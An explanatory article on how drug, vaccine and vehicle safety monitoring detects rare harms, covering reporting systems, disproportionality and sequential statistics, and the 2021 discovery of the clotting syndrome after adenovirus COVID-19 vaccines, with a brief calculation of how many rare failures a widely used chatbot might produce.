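# Drug safety monitoring and vehicle defect reporting as ways to detect one-in-a-million harms, and what they imply for AI

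## Why testing misses rare harms, and who collects reports of them

Post-market surveillance is the search for harm from products already on sale. Far fewer people take part in tests before sale than use the product afterwards. A company may try a vaccine on twenty thousand volunteers and then ship tens of millions of doses. Drug regulators have run organised surveillance since the 1960s and call it pharmacovigilance, and vehicle regulators do the same for defective cars and tyres. In both fields, doctors, patients, drivers and manufacturers report problems to a central office, where staff look for any problem that recurs more often than chance would explain. Governments and AI developers have recently begun to build equivalents for AI systems, some of which have more users than any car model ever had.

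### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose a trial gives a product to $n$ people and none of them comes to harm. The true risk could still be well above zero. If each person independently runs a risk $p$, all $n$ escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ at which so lucky a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 3/n$$

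The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$ when $p$ is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to fellow surgeons who were claiming operations with no complications. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without complications could still have a complication rate of 3%.

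To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-a-million harm, a company would have to run a trial with about three million people.

No vaccine trial comes near that. In early 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines and vaccines may go on sale, reviewed the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. According to the FDA's briefing paper for that review, *Janssen Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine for the Prevention of COVID-19* (2021), 21,895 people in the main trial received the vaccine and 21,888 received a placebo. For any harm that nobody in the vaccinated group experienced, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 7,300. A one-in-a-million harm had roughly a 2% chance of occurring in that group at all, and the group would have had to be 137 times as large to raise that chance to 95%.

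FDA's reviewers wrote that wide use might reveal rarer or more serious events than a trial of some 20,000 recipients could. The median follow-up was also only two months, and the reviewers had too little data to draw conclusions about children, pregnant women or people with weakened immune systems.

The trial appears to have included a case of the rare harm even though the odds were against it, but the case did not expose the risk. A healthy 25-year-old man had a seizure nineteen days after his injection, and two days later a scan showed a clot in one of the large veins that drain the brain. The investigator at first suspected the vaccine, and the company paused the study. After consulting experts, both concluded that the vaccine was not to blame and named a recent infection and an anatomical oddity as possible contributors. *Summary of Reports of Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia Syndrome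 (TTS) in U.S*, a set of slides by Nair, an FDA physician speaking for himself, lists the man as also having had a low platelet count. Clots combined with low platelets are the mark of TTS, the disorder that led US authorities to recommend a pause in use of the vaccine that April. According to the NHS's *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after Ad26.COV2.S Vaccination*, the manufacturer later reported that the man had antibodies of the kind found in TTS patients, but maintained that nobody could establish the cause.

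The 3/n ceiling does not strictly apply to this event, because it assumes no cases and the trial had one. With one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 4,600. Nair counted 15 confirmed TTS cases in 7.98 million US doses by 21 April 2021, just under two per million. At that rate, an arm of 21,895 people would have about a 4% chance of including a case. One case is not enough to tell whether the trial caught a rare event by chance, the real rate was higher than the confirmed cases suggested, or the man's clot had another cause.

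### Who is in a position to notice

One patient's case is weak evidence that a product caused harm, because people also have clots, seizures and heart attacks without using it. How often an event occurs among people who did not use the product is its *background rate*. In the Johnson & Johnson vaccine trial, FDA counted 15 clot-related events in the vaccinated group and 10 in the placebo group, whose injections contained no vaccine. An *adverse event* is any harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. By that definition, the trial's adverse events up to 5 February 2021 included five deaths in the vaccinated group and 20 in the placebo group, seven of them from COVID-19.

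A single buyer is unlikely to detect a one-in-a-million harm. A clinic that gives 2,000 doses of a vaccine with such a harm has a 1 in 500 chance of ever seeing a case. If a patient does develop a clot, the clinic's doctors will have seen clots before and can usually explain this one in some other way. A patient deciding whether to have the injection knows even less. Eight million doses would produce about eight cases, but probably in eight different hospitals, and each will look like bad luck until somebody reviews them together.

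The manufacturer can collect these reports, because complaints about its product tend to come back to it. A regulator can too, and it also has reports on competing products. Neither needs better doctors or engineers than the clinic or the garage has. Detecting rare harms depends instead on *exposure*, the amount of use a product has had, whether in doses, vehicle-years or conversations. Exposure is also the denominator of any rate, so a count of cases means little without it.

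The same sum for AI gives large numbers quickly. OpenAI put the weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That figure counts people. Suppose each of them has ten conversations a week, which is an assumption and not a measurement, and suppose that some kind of failure occurs in one conversation in a million:

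$$1.2\times10^{9} \times 10 \times 10^{-6} = 12{,}000 \text{ failures a week}$$

With one conversation per user, the expected number of failures is 1,200, and with thirty it is 36,000. These totals hold even if failures cluster among certain users or kinds of request, as long as the average rate over all conversations is one in a million.

An individual user who has ten conversations a week would wait about 1,900 years for one such failure. A firm with a thousand employees using the system at that rate would meet one about every two years, and might well blame it on a badly worded request. On these assumptions, OpenAI's servers handle three million conversations in two and a half minutes. The developer therefore has more than enough conversations to encounter these failures, but they may go unrecognised, because the software that records a conversation may not detect that it went wrong, and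 even the user may not notice.

A company has a commercial reason to fix a dangerous product if the danger drives customers away, but customers will not leave over a harm they never hear of or never connect with the product. Lawsuits and newspapers may supply some of the missing pressure, but they also depend on somebody having noticed the harm. That leaves the question of who will find a product's rare failures if its buyers cannot, and what would oblige them to look.

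### Two systems of compulsory and voluntary reports

For medicines and vehicles, legislators answered by putting a duty on the maker and opening a channel to everybody else. The main arrangements are these:

| Where reports go | Who must report | Who else may report | What the authority can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's drug database, long known as FAERS | Manufacturers | Doctors, pharmacists, patients | Require a new warning, a risk programme or more data; withdraw approval |
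| VAERS, the US vaccine database | Manufacturers; health workers, for certain events | Anyone | Revise warnings and vaccination advice; recommend a pause |
| EudraVigilance, the EU database | Companies; national authorities pass on what they receive | Doctors and patients, through a national authority or the company | Change the product information; suspend or revoke the authorisation |
| Yellow Card, the UK scheme | Companies | Health workers and patients | Issue warnings; restrict or withdraw the medicine |
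| NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator | Vehicle and equipment makers | Owners and anyone else | Investigate, demand records, order a recall |

Drug safety monitoring grew out of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and left roughly ten thousand children worldwide with malformed limbs and other defects. It is an odd founding case for a system that detects rare harms, because the harm was common among women who took the drug in the sensitive weeks of early pregnancy. Doctors still took years to connect the drug to the defects, in part because no office was collecting their reports. The United States escaped most of the damage because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application. Congress nevertheless passed the drug amendments of 1962, which made companies prove that a drug works and gave FDA the power to require them to record and report bad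 experiences with approved drugs. Britain started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs, dates from 2001.

VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, began in 1990 under the joint management of FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By Nair's figures, it received about 50,000 reports a year before 2021, and perhaps 10 to 15% of them concerned serious events.

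Most reports in these databases are *spontaneous*, meaning that a doctor, patient or company sent them in without a study having asked. The rules are written so that reporters don't have to judge the cause. Under FDA's conditions for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, anyone giving the injections had to report every serious adverse event to VAERS "regardless of attribution to vaccination", along with errors in giving the vaccine and any COVID-19 case that ended in hospital or death. The manufacturer had to pass on serious events within fifteen days and send FDA a monthly summary with running totals. Vaccinated people could join V-safe, a smartphone programme that sent them surveys by text message. If someone replied that they had missed work or needed medical care, a call centre followed up and filed a report where appropriate.

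European patients receive similar advice. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks anyone with a suspected side effect to report it, even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the effect. As a result, the databases include many coincidences, but a better rule is hard to think of, because a doctor or patient with a single case is poorly placed to tell what caused it.

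The American databases described in older literature changed in 2026. On 11 March, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Until then, FDA reported, it had handled about six million reports a year in seven separate databases, at a cost of about $37 million. AEMS replaces FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, and publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. FDA planned to add reports on medical devices, foods and tobacco products by the end of May. It listed VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, but also said that it manages VAERS jointly with CDC and will display VAERS data in AEMS. FDA's AEMS page still uses the name FAERS for the drug reports.

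*The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, a critical commentary in The Scientist on the launch of AEMS, points out that the system gives the number of reports on a drug but not the number of people who took it. Insurers, pharmacy managers and health systems hold the American data on drug use, so nobody can work out a rate from AEMS alone or use its raw counts to rank two drugs by safety. The commentary also repeats an estimate from unnamed experts that only about 10% of adverse events reach such a system. At that level of *under-reporting*, the eight cases in eight million doses would yield less than one report. Doctors presumably report a strange and severe illness more often than a headache, which is why the system can work at all for rare harms.

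A pattern that remains despite these difficulties is called a *signal*, a sign of a possible new harm that calls for investigation but does not yet prove a cause. A 2007 law requires FDA to screen its drug reports every two weeks and publish what it finds each quarter. FDA warns against reading too much into the resulting list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, because a drug's appearance there means only that the agency has begun to evaluate a possible risk. If the evaluation confirms the risk, FDA can require a label change or a formal risk-management programme, or gather more data.

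### Vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has taken complaints from car owners for decades. A driver can file one by telephone or online without proving that the car was at fault, much as a patient can report a suspected side effect. Manufacturers' duties used to be narrower. A company had to notify NHTSA and recall a product once it decided the product had a safety defect, but until then it kept most of what it knew in its own files.

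The Firestone tyre failures exposed the weakness of that arrangement. In the 1990s the treads of certain Firestone tyres, many of them fitted to the Ford Explorer, peeled off at high speed, and some of the vehicles rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths in the United States. Ford had begun replacing tyres in several other countries before the American recall of August 2000, but American law did not require it to tell NHTSA. Congress passed the TREAD Act within months of the recall.

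The Act created *early warning reporting*. Every quarter, the larger vehicle makers send NHTSA counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints and reports from dealers and field staff, sorted by model and component, and the claims they have received over deaths and injuries. They must also report safety campaigns abroad. They supply production figures too, which give NHTSA at least a rough denominator that FDA's drug database lacks. But a count of warranty claims for a component is far less detailed than a doctor's account of a patient.

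NHTSA's powers differ from FDA's because the products differ. A drug with a rare side effect often stays on sale with a stronger warning because its benefits may still outweigh the risk, whereas a faulty tyre has no benefit over a sound one. When NHTSA finds a pattern, it can open an investigation, demand documents from the manufacturer and eventually order a recall, with repairs free to the owner. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, though some do so under pressure from an ongoing investigation.

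## How a pattern is found in a pile of reports

Three quantities determine how many reports a rare harm produces on average:

$$\text{expected reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{true rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

If a harm occurs once in a million uses and one case in ten reaches the database, ten million uses lead to one report and fifty million lead to five.

The actual number of reports will vary around that average. If cases arise independently, it follows the Poisson distribution, in which a count with average $\mu$ equals $k$ with probability $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. After ten million uses, there is a 37% chance that no report has arrived. Analysts commonly disregard any combination of product and event with fewer than three reports, and the chance of having at least three by then is only 8%. That chance rises to 88% after fifty million uses and 95% after about 63 million.

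Those few reports arrive among many others. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted over 32 million reports in FDA's new public system. Occasionally a single report is enough to signal a problem. Training slides from DCVMN (2026), a network of vaccine makers in developing countries, list single "striking cases" as a source of signals and describe single cases of rare events as easy to identify. For less striking cases, regulators rely on software that compares report counts.

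### Comparing one product with all the others

Even without exposure figures, analysts can check whether an event takes up an unusually large part of a product's reports. *Disproportionality* means that an event's share of one product's reports is larger than its share of all other products' reports. The standard formulas, which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out, all start from a table of four counts. Here is an invented example:

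| | The event | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

The event makes up 2% of the product's reports and about 0.1% of the reports on everything else. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{100/99{,}000} \approx 19.8$$

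The reporting odds ratio (ROR) replaces the shares with odds, dividing reports of the event by reports of everything else:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{20/980}{100/98{,}900} \approx 20.2$$

The two are close because the event is a small part of both rows. For the ROR, analysts also work out a 95% confidence interval. Its width depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, so the smallest count matters most:

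$$e^{\ln 20.2 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{1/20 + 1/980 + 1/100 + 1/98{,}900}} \approx 12.4 \text{ to } 32.8$$

Analysts usually flag a pair if it has at least three reports and the lower end of this interval is above 1. The usual PRR test requires three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. The example passes easily, with a chi-square of about 282.

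A ratio of 20 does not mean users of the product run twenty times the normal risk. Suppose the same 20 people fall ill but the product causes fewer minor complaints, so the other reports drop from 980 to 490. The PRR rises to about 39, although the product is no more dangerous. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes two attempts to compare these ratios with measured risks. One team examined 125 adverse effects of six drugs and found that the ratios correlated only weakly with the results of Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical studies. Another found good agreement for 15 drug-event pairs, but it had picked pairs for which the evidence was already strong enough for European regulators to act.

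### Small counts and shrinkage

Simple ratios become unstable when the expected count is tiny. The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that the pair would have if product and event were unrelated. In the example, the product accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 reports and the event for 120, so the expected number is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 120}{100{,}000} = 1.2$$

The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, which makes each extra unit a doubling. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a correction, now in common use, that adds half a report to both numbers:

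$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{20+0.5}{1.2+0.5} = \log_2\frac{20.5}{1.7} \approx 3.6$$

Without the added halves it would be 4.1. The correction works like adding a little imaginary data in which the observed and expected counts agree, and it makes hardly any difference once there are many real reports.

Shrinkage makes a large difference when there is only one report. If a database of 100,000 reports has 100 for a product and 10 for an event, the expected number for the pair is 0.01. A single report then gives a raw ratio of 100, five times the ratio in the table above. But a large database contains a great many pairs with expected counts this low, and some will have a report by chance. Shrinkage reduces the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 3.

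The lower limit of the IC's 95% interval settles whether such a pair counts. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a screen of FDA's reports on an eye drop, gives the usual approximation, where $n$ is the observed count:

$$\text{IC}_{025} = \text{IC} - 3.3\,(n+0.5)^{-1/2} - 2\,(n+0.5)^{-3/2}$$

A pair is a potential signal if this limit is above zero. With 0.01 reports expected, the limit is −2.2 after one report, −0.3 after two and 0.7 after three, so the third report makes the pair a potential signal. With 100 expected, the limit stays below zero until the count reaches 124, which is 24 more than expected. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that, for this reason, true harms with high expected counts may never be detected statistically.

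Other shrinkage methods differ mainly in how they set the amount of correction. The multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, for example, estimates it from the whole database. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* required positive results from this method, the IC, the PRR and the ROR before calling a signal "high-confidence". Agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same counts and a batch of bad reports would skew them all in the same direction.

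### Comparing reports with the background rate

If analysts know how much a product is used, they don't have to compare its reports with reports on other products. In an *observed-to-expected comparison*, they compare the number of reported cases with the number that the background rate would produce by chance. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains the difference using itraconazole, an antifungal drug. If seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses in a database and the drug has 800 diagnoses, a method that ignores exposure gives an expected count of eight seizures, however many patients took the drug. Insurance records show how many people took it and for how long, so analysts can base the expected number on actual use instead.

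As an invented case, suppose an illness strikes 1.3 people in a million each year whether or not they use a product. Twenty million people take the product once, and investigators count the cases that begin in the next four weeks, which is a thirteenth of a year:

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1.3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{13} = 2 \text{ expected cases}$$

By the Poisson formula, five or more cases would occur by chance about one time in 20, and eight or more about one time in 900, so investigators with eight reports would have good reason to worry.

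The comparison depends on an accurate background rate. If the illness is twice as common as the investigators thought, the expected number is four, and eight or more cases would occur by chance about once in twenty. Rates for very rare illnesses are often uncertain by that much, partly because hospitals record the same illness under different names. Investigators therefore write a *case definition*, the criteria for whether a report counts as the event. They have to apply the same criteria to the reports and to the records behind the background rate, or the two numbers won't be comparable.

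Missing reports also make a product look safer than it is. If the product causes one extra case per million, its twenty million users will have 22 cases instead of two. If doctors report a tenth of them, the database receives 2.2 on average, close to the two that investigators expect from nearly complete medical records. The product appears harmless even though it increased the number of cases elevenfold. An excess of reports over the background rate is therefore strong evidence of harm, since the true excess is probably larger, but the lack of an excess is weak evidence of safety.

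### Looking every week

Reports keep arriving, so a regulator's staff want to repeat this comparison every week. If they test at the 5% significance level each time, they will eventually raise a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks of accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with fifty checks it is about 32%.

Sequential tests solve this by setting a higher bar at the start and keeping it there. The older kind, which Abraham Wald devised for wartime factory inspection, requires the analyst to name one particular increase in risk to test for. Nobody knows in advance how much a new vaccine might raise the risk of an unforeseen illness. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT) uses whatever increase fits the data best. With $c$ cases observed and $\mu$ expected, and $c$ larger than $\mu$, the test statistic is

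$$\text{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu)$$

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the count would be if the true average were $c$ than if it were $\mu$. Before surveillance begins, the analysts choose the total chance of a false alarm they will accept and the expected count at which they will stop. Those choices fix the threshold, which is about 3.5 for a 5% total chance and a stop at ten expected cases.

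In the example with two expected cases, six observed cases give a test statistic of 2.6 and seven give 3.8, so the seventh case triggers the alarm. A single test at the 5% level would have triggered at six. Being able to look at any time therefore requires one extra case here, which seems a small drawback. The alarm can also come very early, after only three cases, if they occur before the expected count reaches about 0.4. The method works best where data on exposure and cases arrive together in an orderly stream, so American vaccine researchers use it mainly on medical records.

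### What distorts the counts

Under-reporting is the best-documented weakness. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions (2006)*, a systematic review, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At those rates, it would take between 28 million and 250 million uses for a one-in-a-million harm to produce five reports. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs had a lower median, 85%, which gives some support to the idea that doctors report grave and unusual events more readily. But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. The review is twenty years old and predates much online reporting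 by patients, but García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems.

Under-reporting has little effect on a disproportionality ratio if it reduces all kinds of reports by the same proportion. If only a tenth of the reports in the worked table had arrived, the product would have 2 reports of the event among 100, the others would have 10 among 9,900, and the PRR would still be 19.8. However, the product's two reports would fall short of the minimum of three.

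Uneven reporting is worse, and publicity can cause it. After a newspaper story or an official warning, doctors look for the event and report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. If publicity tripled the reports of the event in the worked table, the PRR would rise from 20 to 57 with no change in anyone's risk. Publicity about one product can also increase reports for related ones. After the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could destroy muscle tissue, reports of the same damage increased for other statins. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend tracking the PRR over time to see whether it rose before or after the publicity. They add that recent studies suggest publicity has less effect on signal detection than previously thought.

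Duplicates arise when, for example, a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer all report the same case. If a pair's expected count is 0.01, three copies of one report are enough to put it over the IC threshold. Software can remove many duplicates, but no method is reliable enough to serve as a standard. Cutroneo and colleagues describe some of the duplication in FDA's drug database as extreme, and they advise analysts to check by eye the reports that remain after software has removed duplicates.

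Reports about one product can also hide another product's harm. Suppose the event in the worked table is a type of bleeding, and the database receives 1,900 more reports of it for a well-known blood thinner. The event now makes up 2% of the reports on other products as well, so the PRR falls from 19.8 to 1.0 even though nothing about the original product has changed. Analysts call this masking. They can undo it by removing the blood thinner's reports and recalculating the PRR, but someone has to suspect it first.

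Testing many pairs also produces false signals by chance. If analysts test 10,000 pairs in which the product has no effect, and each has a 2.5% chance of an interval wholly above 1, they should expect about 250 false signals. The minimum of three reports and the shrinkage terms reduce that number but don't eliminate the problem. Loke and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a public database and an online calculator can quickly run hundreds of comparisons and publish whichever are positive. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, which found that most had not dealt adequately with multiple testing.

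Even when a ratio is large and statistically solid, the product may not have caused the harm, because people who take a product differ from people who don't. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs collect pancreatitis reports whether or not they cause it. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Serious adverse reaction associated with the COVID-19 vaccines*, calculated RORs from VAERS reports on adults up to the end of April 2021. Clots in the veins were reported disproportionately often for all three vaccines then used in the United States, with RORs of 8.6 for Johnson & Johnson, 4.5 for Pfizer and 2.5 for Moderna. But COVID-19 itself causes clots, the reports on other vaccines went back to 2010, and American authorities had paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over clots that same month. The ratios alone could not separate a reaction to a vaccine from the effects of the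 pandemic and the news coverage.

### How often signals prove real, and how early they come

A high ratio is only the start of an investigation. Staff check whether the product's label already lists the event, then read the reports to see when the illness began, what else the patient was taking and whether the cases resemble one another. Ball and Dal Pan, both FDA officials, write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (2022) that judging whether a drug caused a reaction still depends mainly on expert opinion, and that much of the useful clinical detail is in the free-text narrative. FDA's downloadable data omits the narratives, which may identify patients, so outside researchers have to file freedom-of-information requests for them.

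This probably helps explain why the success rate depends so much on whose signals one counts. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed the potential signals that FDA published between 2008 and 2019. There were 603 of them, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). FDA had resolved 68.5% by December 2021, and 78.0% of those had led to regulatory action. About 53% of all the signals had therefore led to action, and nearly a third were still unresolved.

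The figure applies only to signals that FDA staff had already judged worth evaluating. Regulatory action also does not prove that a product caused harm. Cutroneo and colleagues note that some reactions are listed in official product information only as a precaution, without real evidence that the product caused them.

Signals that outside researchers publish have a much poorer record. Loke and colleagues found 56 new suspected reactions to 24 drugs in papers from 2017 to 2021, and in June 2023 searched for later studies that had tested them. They found no confirmation for any of them. In one case, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, a later study of patients had found no link with adverse birth outcomes. The other papers had been cited a median of seven times, but nobody appeared to have checked their claims. The status of most of these signals is therefore unknown, and it would be wrong to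 count all 56 as false alarms. In an earlier study of published case reports, the same group found that 52 of 63 had received no detailed evaluation and that controlled studies later supported three.

*EMA's Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data (2010)* describes a retrospective test of whether a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) screen of the European database would have detected drug problems sooner than regulators did. For reactions from September 2003 to March 2007, the screen was earlier in 53.6% of cases, and the methods regulators were using at the time were earlier in about 20%, as Macdonald (2010) reported in *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study*. This is a good reason to use both. But the test included only problems that regulators had already investigated, so it can't show how well either approach detects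 harms that everyone missed.

### Which harms are detectable

Rarity alone is a poor guide to whether reports will expose a harm. The background rate matters at least as much, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much. Let $p$ be the risk that a product adds, $q$ the chance that a user would have had the event anyway in the same period, and $r$ the share of cases that people report. After $N$ uses, the product has added $Nrp$ reports to a background of $Nrq$, and the background count varies by chance by roughly its own square root. If investigators want the addition to be three times as large as that variation, they need

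$$Nrp \ge 3\sqrt{Nrq}, \quad \text{so} \quad N \ge \frac{9q}{rp^2}$$

If a product causes a harm once in a million uses and 10% of cases are reported, detecting the harm takes about 90 million uses when the event is equally rare without the product. It takes 90 billion if one user in a thousand would have had the event anyway. A drug that caused one extra heart attack per million patients could therefore stay on sale for decades without anyone finding out from reports.

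A short delay between use and harm keeps $q$ small, because fewer coincidental cases occur in four weeks than in a year. It also helps doctors make the connection, since they are far more likely to ask about last week's injection than about one from ten years ago. Cutroneo and colleagues include late-onset reactions among the harms that report screening should find, but detecting them depends on somebody remembering the product.

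A distinctive signature also helps investigators separate a few unusual cases from many ordinary ones. Yan and colleagues counted 887 reports of clots in the veins after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by the end of April 2021. A search for clots alone would have returned Nair's 15 confirmed TTS cases among those hundreds, but their low platelet counts made them stand out. Regulators keep lists of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious and usually caused by a drug. One is torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports the best source of data on such events, which trials and medical-record databases may miss.

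None of this helps unless somebody suspects the product. Ball and Dal Pan list four things a company must have before it is obliged to file a report with FDA: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. Reporting varies widely even when the cause should be fairly obvious. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, is usually a reaction to a drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A one-in-a-million harm would take 125 million uses to produce five reports at the Canadian rate, and about seven million at the Australian rate.

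## The clotting disorder found after two COVID-19 vaccines

Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) combines blood clots with a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, so a patient can have a clot in the brain and bleed at the same time. Doctors in Europe noticed it in early 2021 in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and American authorities found it after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine a few weeks later. Both vaccines use a modified adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines deliver genetic instructions as messenger RNA (mRNA) and contain no virus.

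TTS was about as easy to detect as a rare harm can be, because it is severe, usually starts within three weeks of the injection, and is otherwise very rare. Even so, the first official count of clots looked normal.

### Doctors notice a strange combination

*Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* (Buoninfante, Andeweg and colleagues, 2022), a summary of an EMA workshop, reports that the first cases were found in Austria and Denmark. Several countries stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine while they investigated. EMA (2021) saw no indication that the vaccine was responsible. By 10 March it knew of 30 reports of clots among close to five million vaccinated people in the European Economic Area, a rate no higher than in the general population.

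That comparison could hardly have revealed TTS, because a few very unusual clots made no visible difference to the total. Roughly one adult in a thousand develops a clot in a vein each year, so five million people would have about 190 clots in any two weeks, vaccinated or not. Only 30 were reported, presumably because few doctors report an ordinary clot in a vaccinated patient.

Norwegian doctors recognised the pattern from their patients' symptoms. National Geographic reported that Steinar Madsen of the Norwegian Medicines Agency spoke of "a very special picture" of symptoms, which the country's leading haematologist had never quite seen before. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (Schultz, Sørvoll and colleagues, 2021) described five health workers aged 32 to 54 who fell ill seven to ten days after their first dose. Three of them died. According to NEJM Journal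 Watch, 132,686 people in Norway had received a dose, so the five cases amounted to about 38 per million.

Four of the five had cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST), a clot in the large veins that drain the brain. If CVST affects ten people in a million each year, a group of that size should have 0.05 cases in two weeks, and four or more would occur by chance about once in four million. The rate of the disorder after vaccination is much less certain. With only five cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from 12 to 88 per million, and the place where a cluster is first noticed has probably had more than its share of cases.

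British doctors also detected the disorder through their own patients. UCLH, a London hospital trust, credits its haematologist Marie Scully and Will Lester of Birmingham as the first UK clinicians to spot the link. Doctors then compared cases at daily meetings during the vaccination campaign. No screening program could have replaced these discussions at that stage, because nobody had yet set one up to search for clots and low platelets together.

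### The antibody test

The combination of clots and low platelet counts resembled a known reaction to heparin, a common anti-clotting drug. Some patients on heparin make antibodies against complexes of the drug and platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. The complexes of antibody, drug and protein activate more platelets, which release more PF4, so more complexes form. The resulting clots use up platelets, so the count falls. The vaccinated patients showed the same pattern without having taken heparin.

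A laboratory at Universitätsmedizin Greifswald, in northern Germany, tested the idea within days. It received its first patient sample at noon on Tuesday 16 March and had results pointing to a mechanism by that Friday (Universitätsmedizin Greifswald, 2021). *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues, 2021) later described 11 patients from Germany and Austria. Nine were women, the median age was 36, and six died. The researchers also screened blood from other people with suspected vaccine-related clots. All 28 patients whose blood reacted to PF4 and heparin in the screening test had antibodies that activated platelets in the presence of PF4, even without heparin.

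Because the researchers chose those 28 for their positive screening tests, the result can't show how common the antibodies are among vaccinated people with clots. Other patient series help show this. In *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*, a review of 59 papers, Favas, Lall and colleagues (2023) report that the Norwegian doctors found high antibody levels in all five of their patients and that Scully's group found them in 22 of 23.

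A hospital could now get strong evidence about a single patient, which counts of reports cannot provide. The laboratory work also suggested treating patients with immune globulin, a widely available blood product that blocked the platelet activation. Heparin, the usual treatment for clots, was suspected of doing harm. WHO guidance later recommended immune globulin with anti-clotting drugs other than heparin, and heparin only where those drugs are unavailable.

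### What the European counts could show

EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) gives the findings its safety committee reported on 18 March. About 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the committee had 469 reports of clots of all kinds. This was fewer than it would have expected without any vaccine, and it concluded that the overall risk of clots had not risen.

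But the committee had also counted narrower categories of events. Among people under 50, within 14 days of vaccination, it expected 1.35 cases of CVST and found 12. It expected fewer than one case of disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form in blood vessels throughout the body, and found five. It found no such excess among older people.

If 1.35 was the right expected number of cases, 12 or more would occur by chance about once in 45 million times. EMA still called a causal link possible but unproven. Its background rates came from before the pandemic, and COVID-19 itself often causes clotting disorders, so the expected number may have been too low. But the true background rate would have had to be about five times EMA's figure for chance to be a plausible explanation, and nothing in the statement suggests an error that large. EMA was probably reluctant to declare a cause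 from 12 reports rather than doubtful that something unusual was happening.

After the review, France, Italy, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and at least seven other countries said they would resume vaccination, while Denmark, Sweden and Norway kept the vaccine on hold, as Jones reported in The Scientist.

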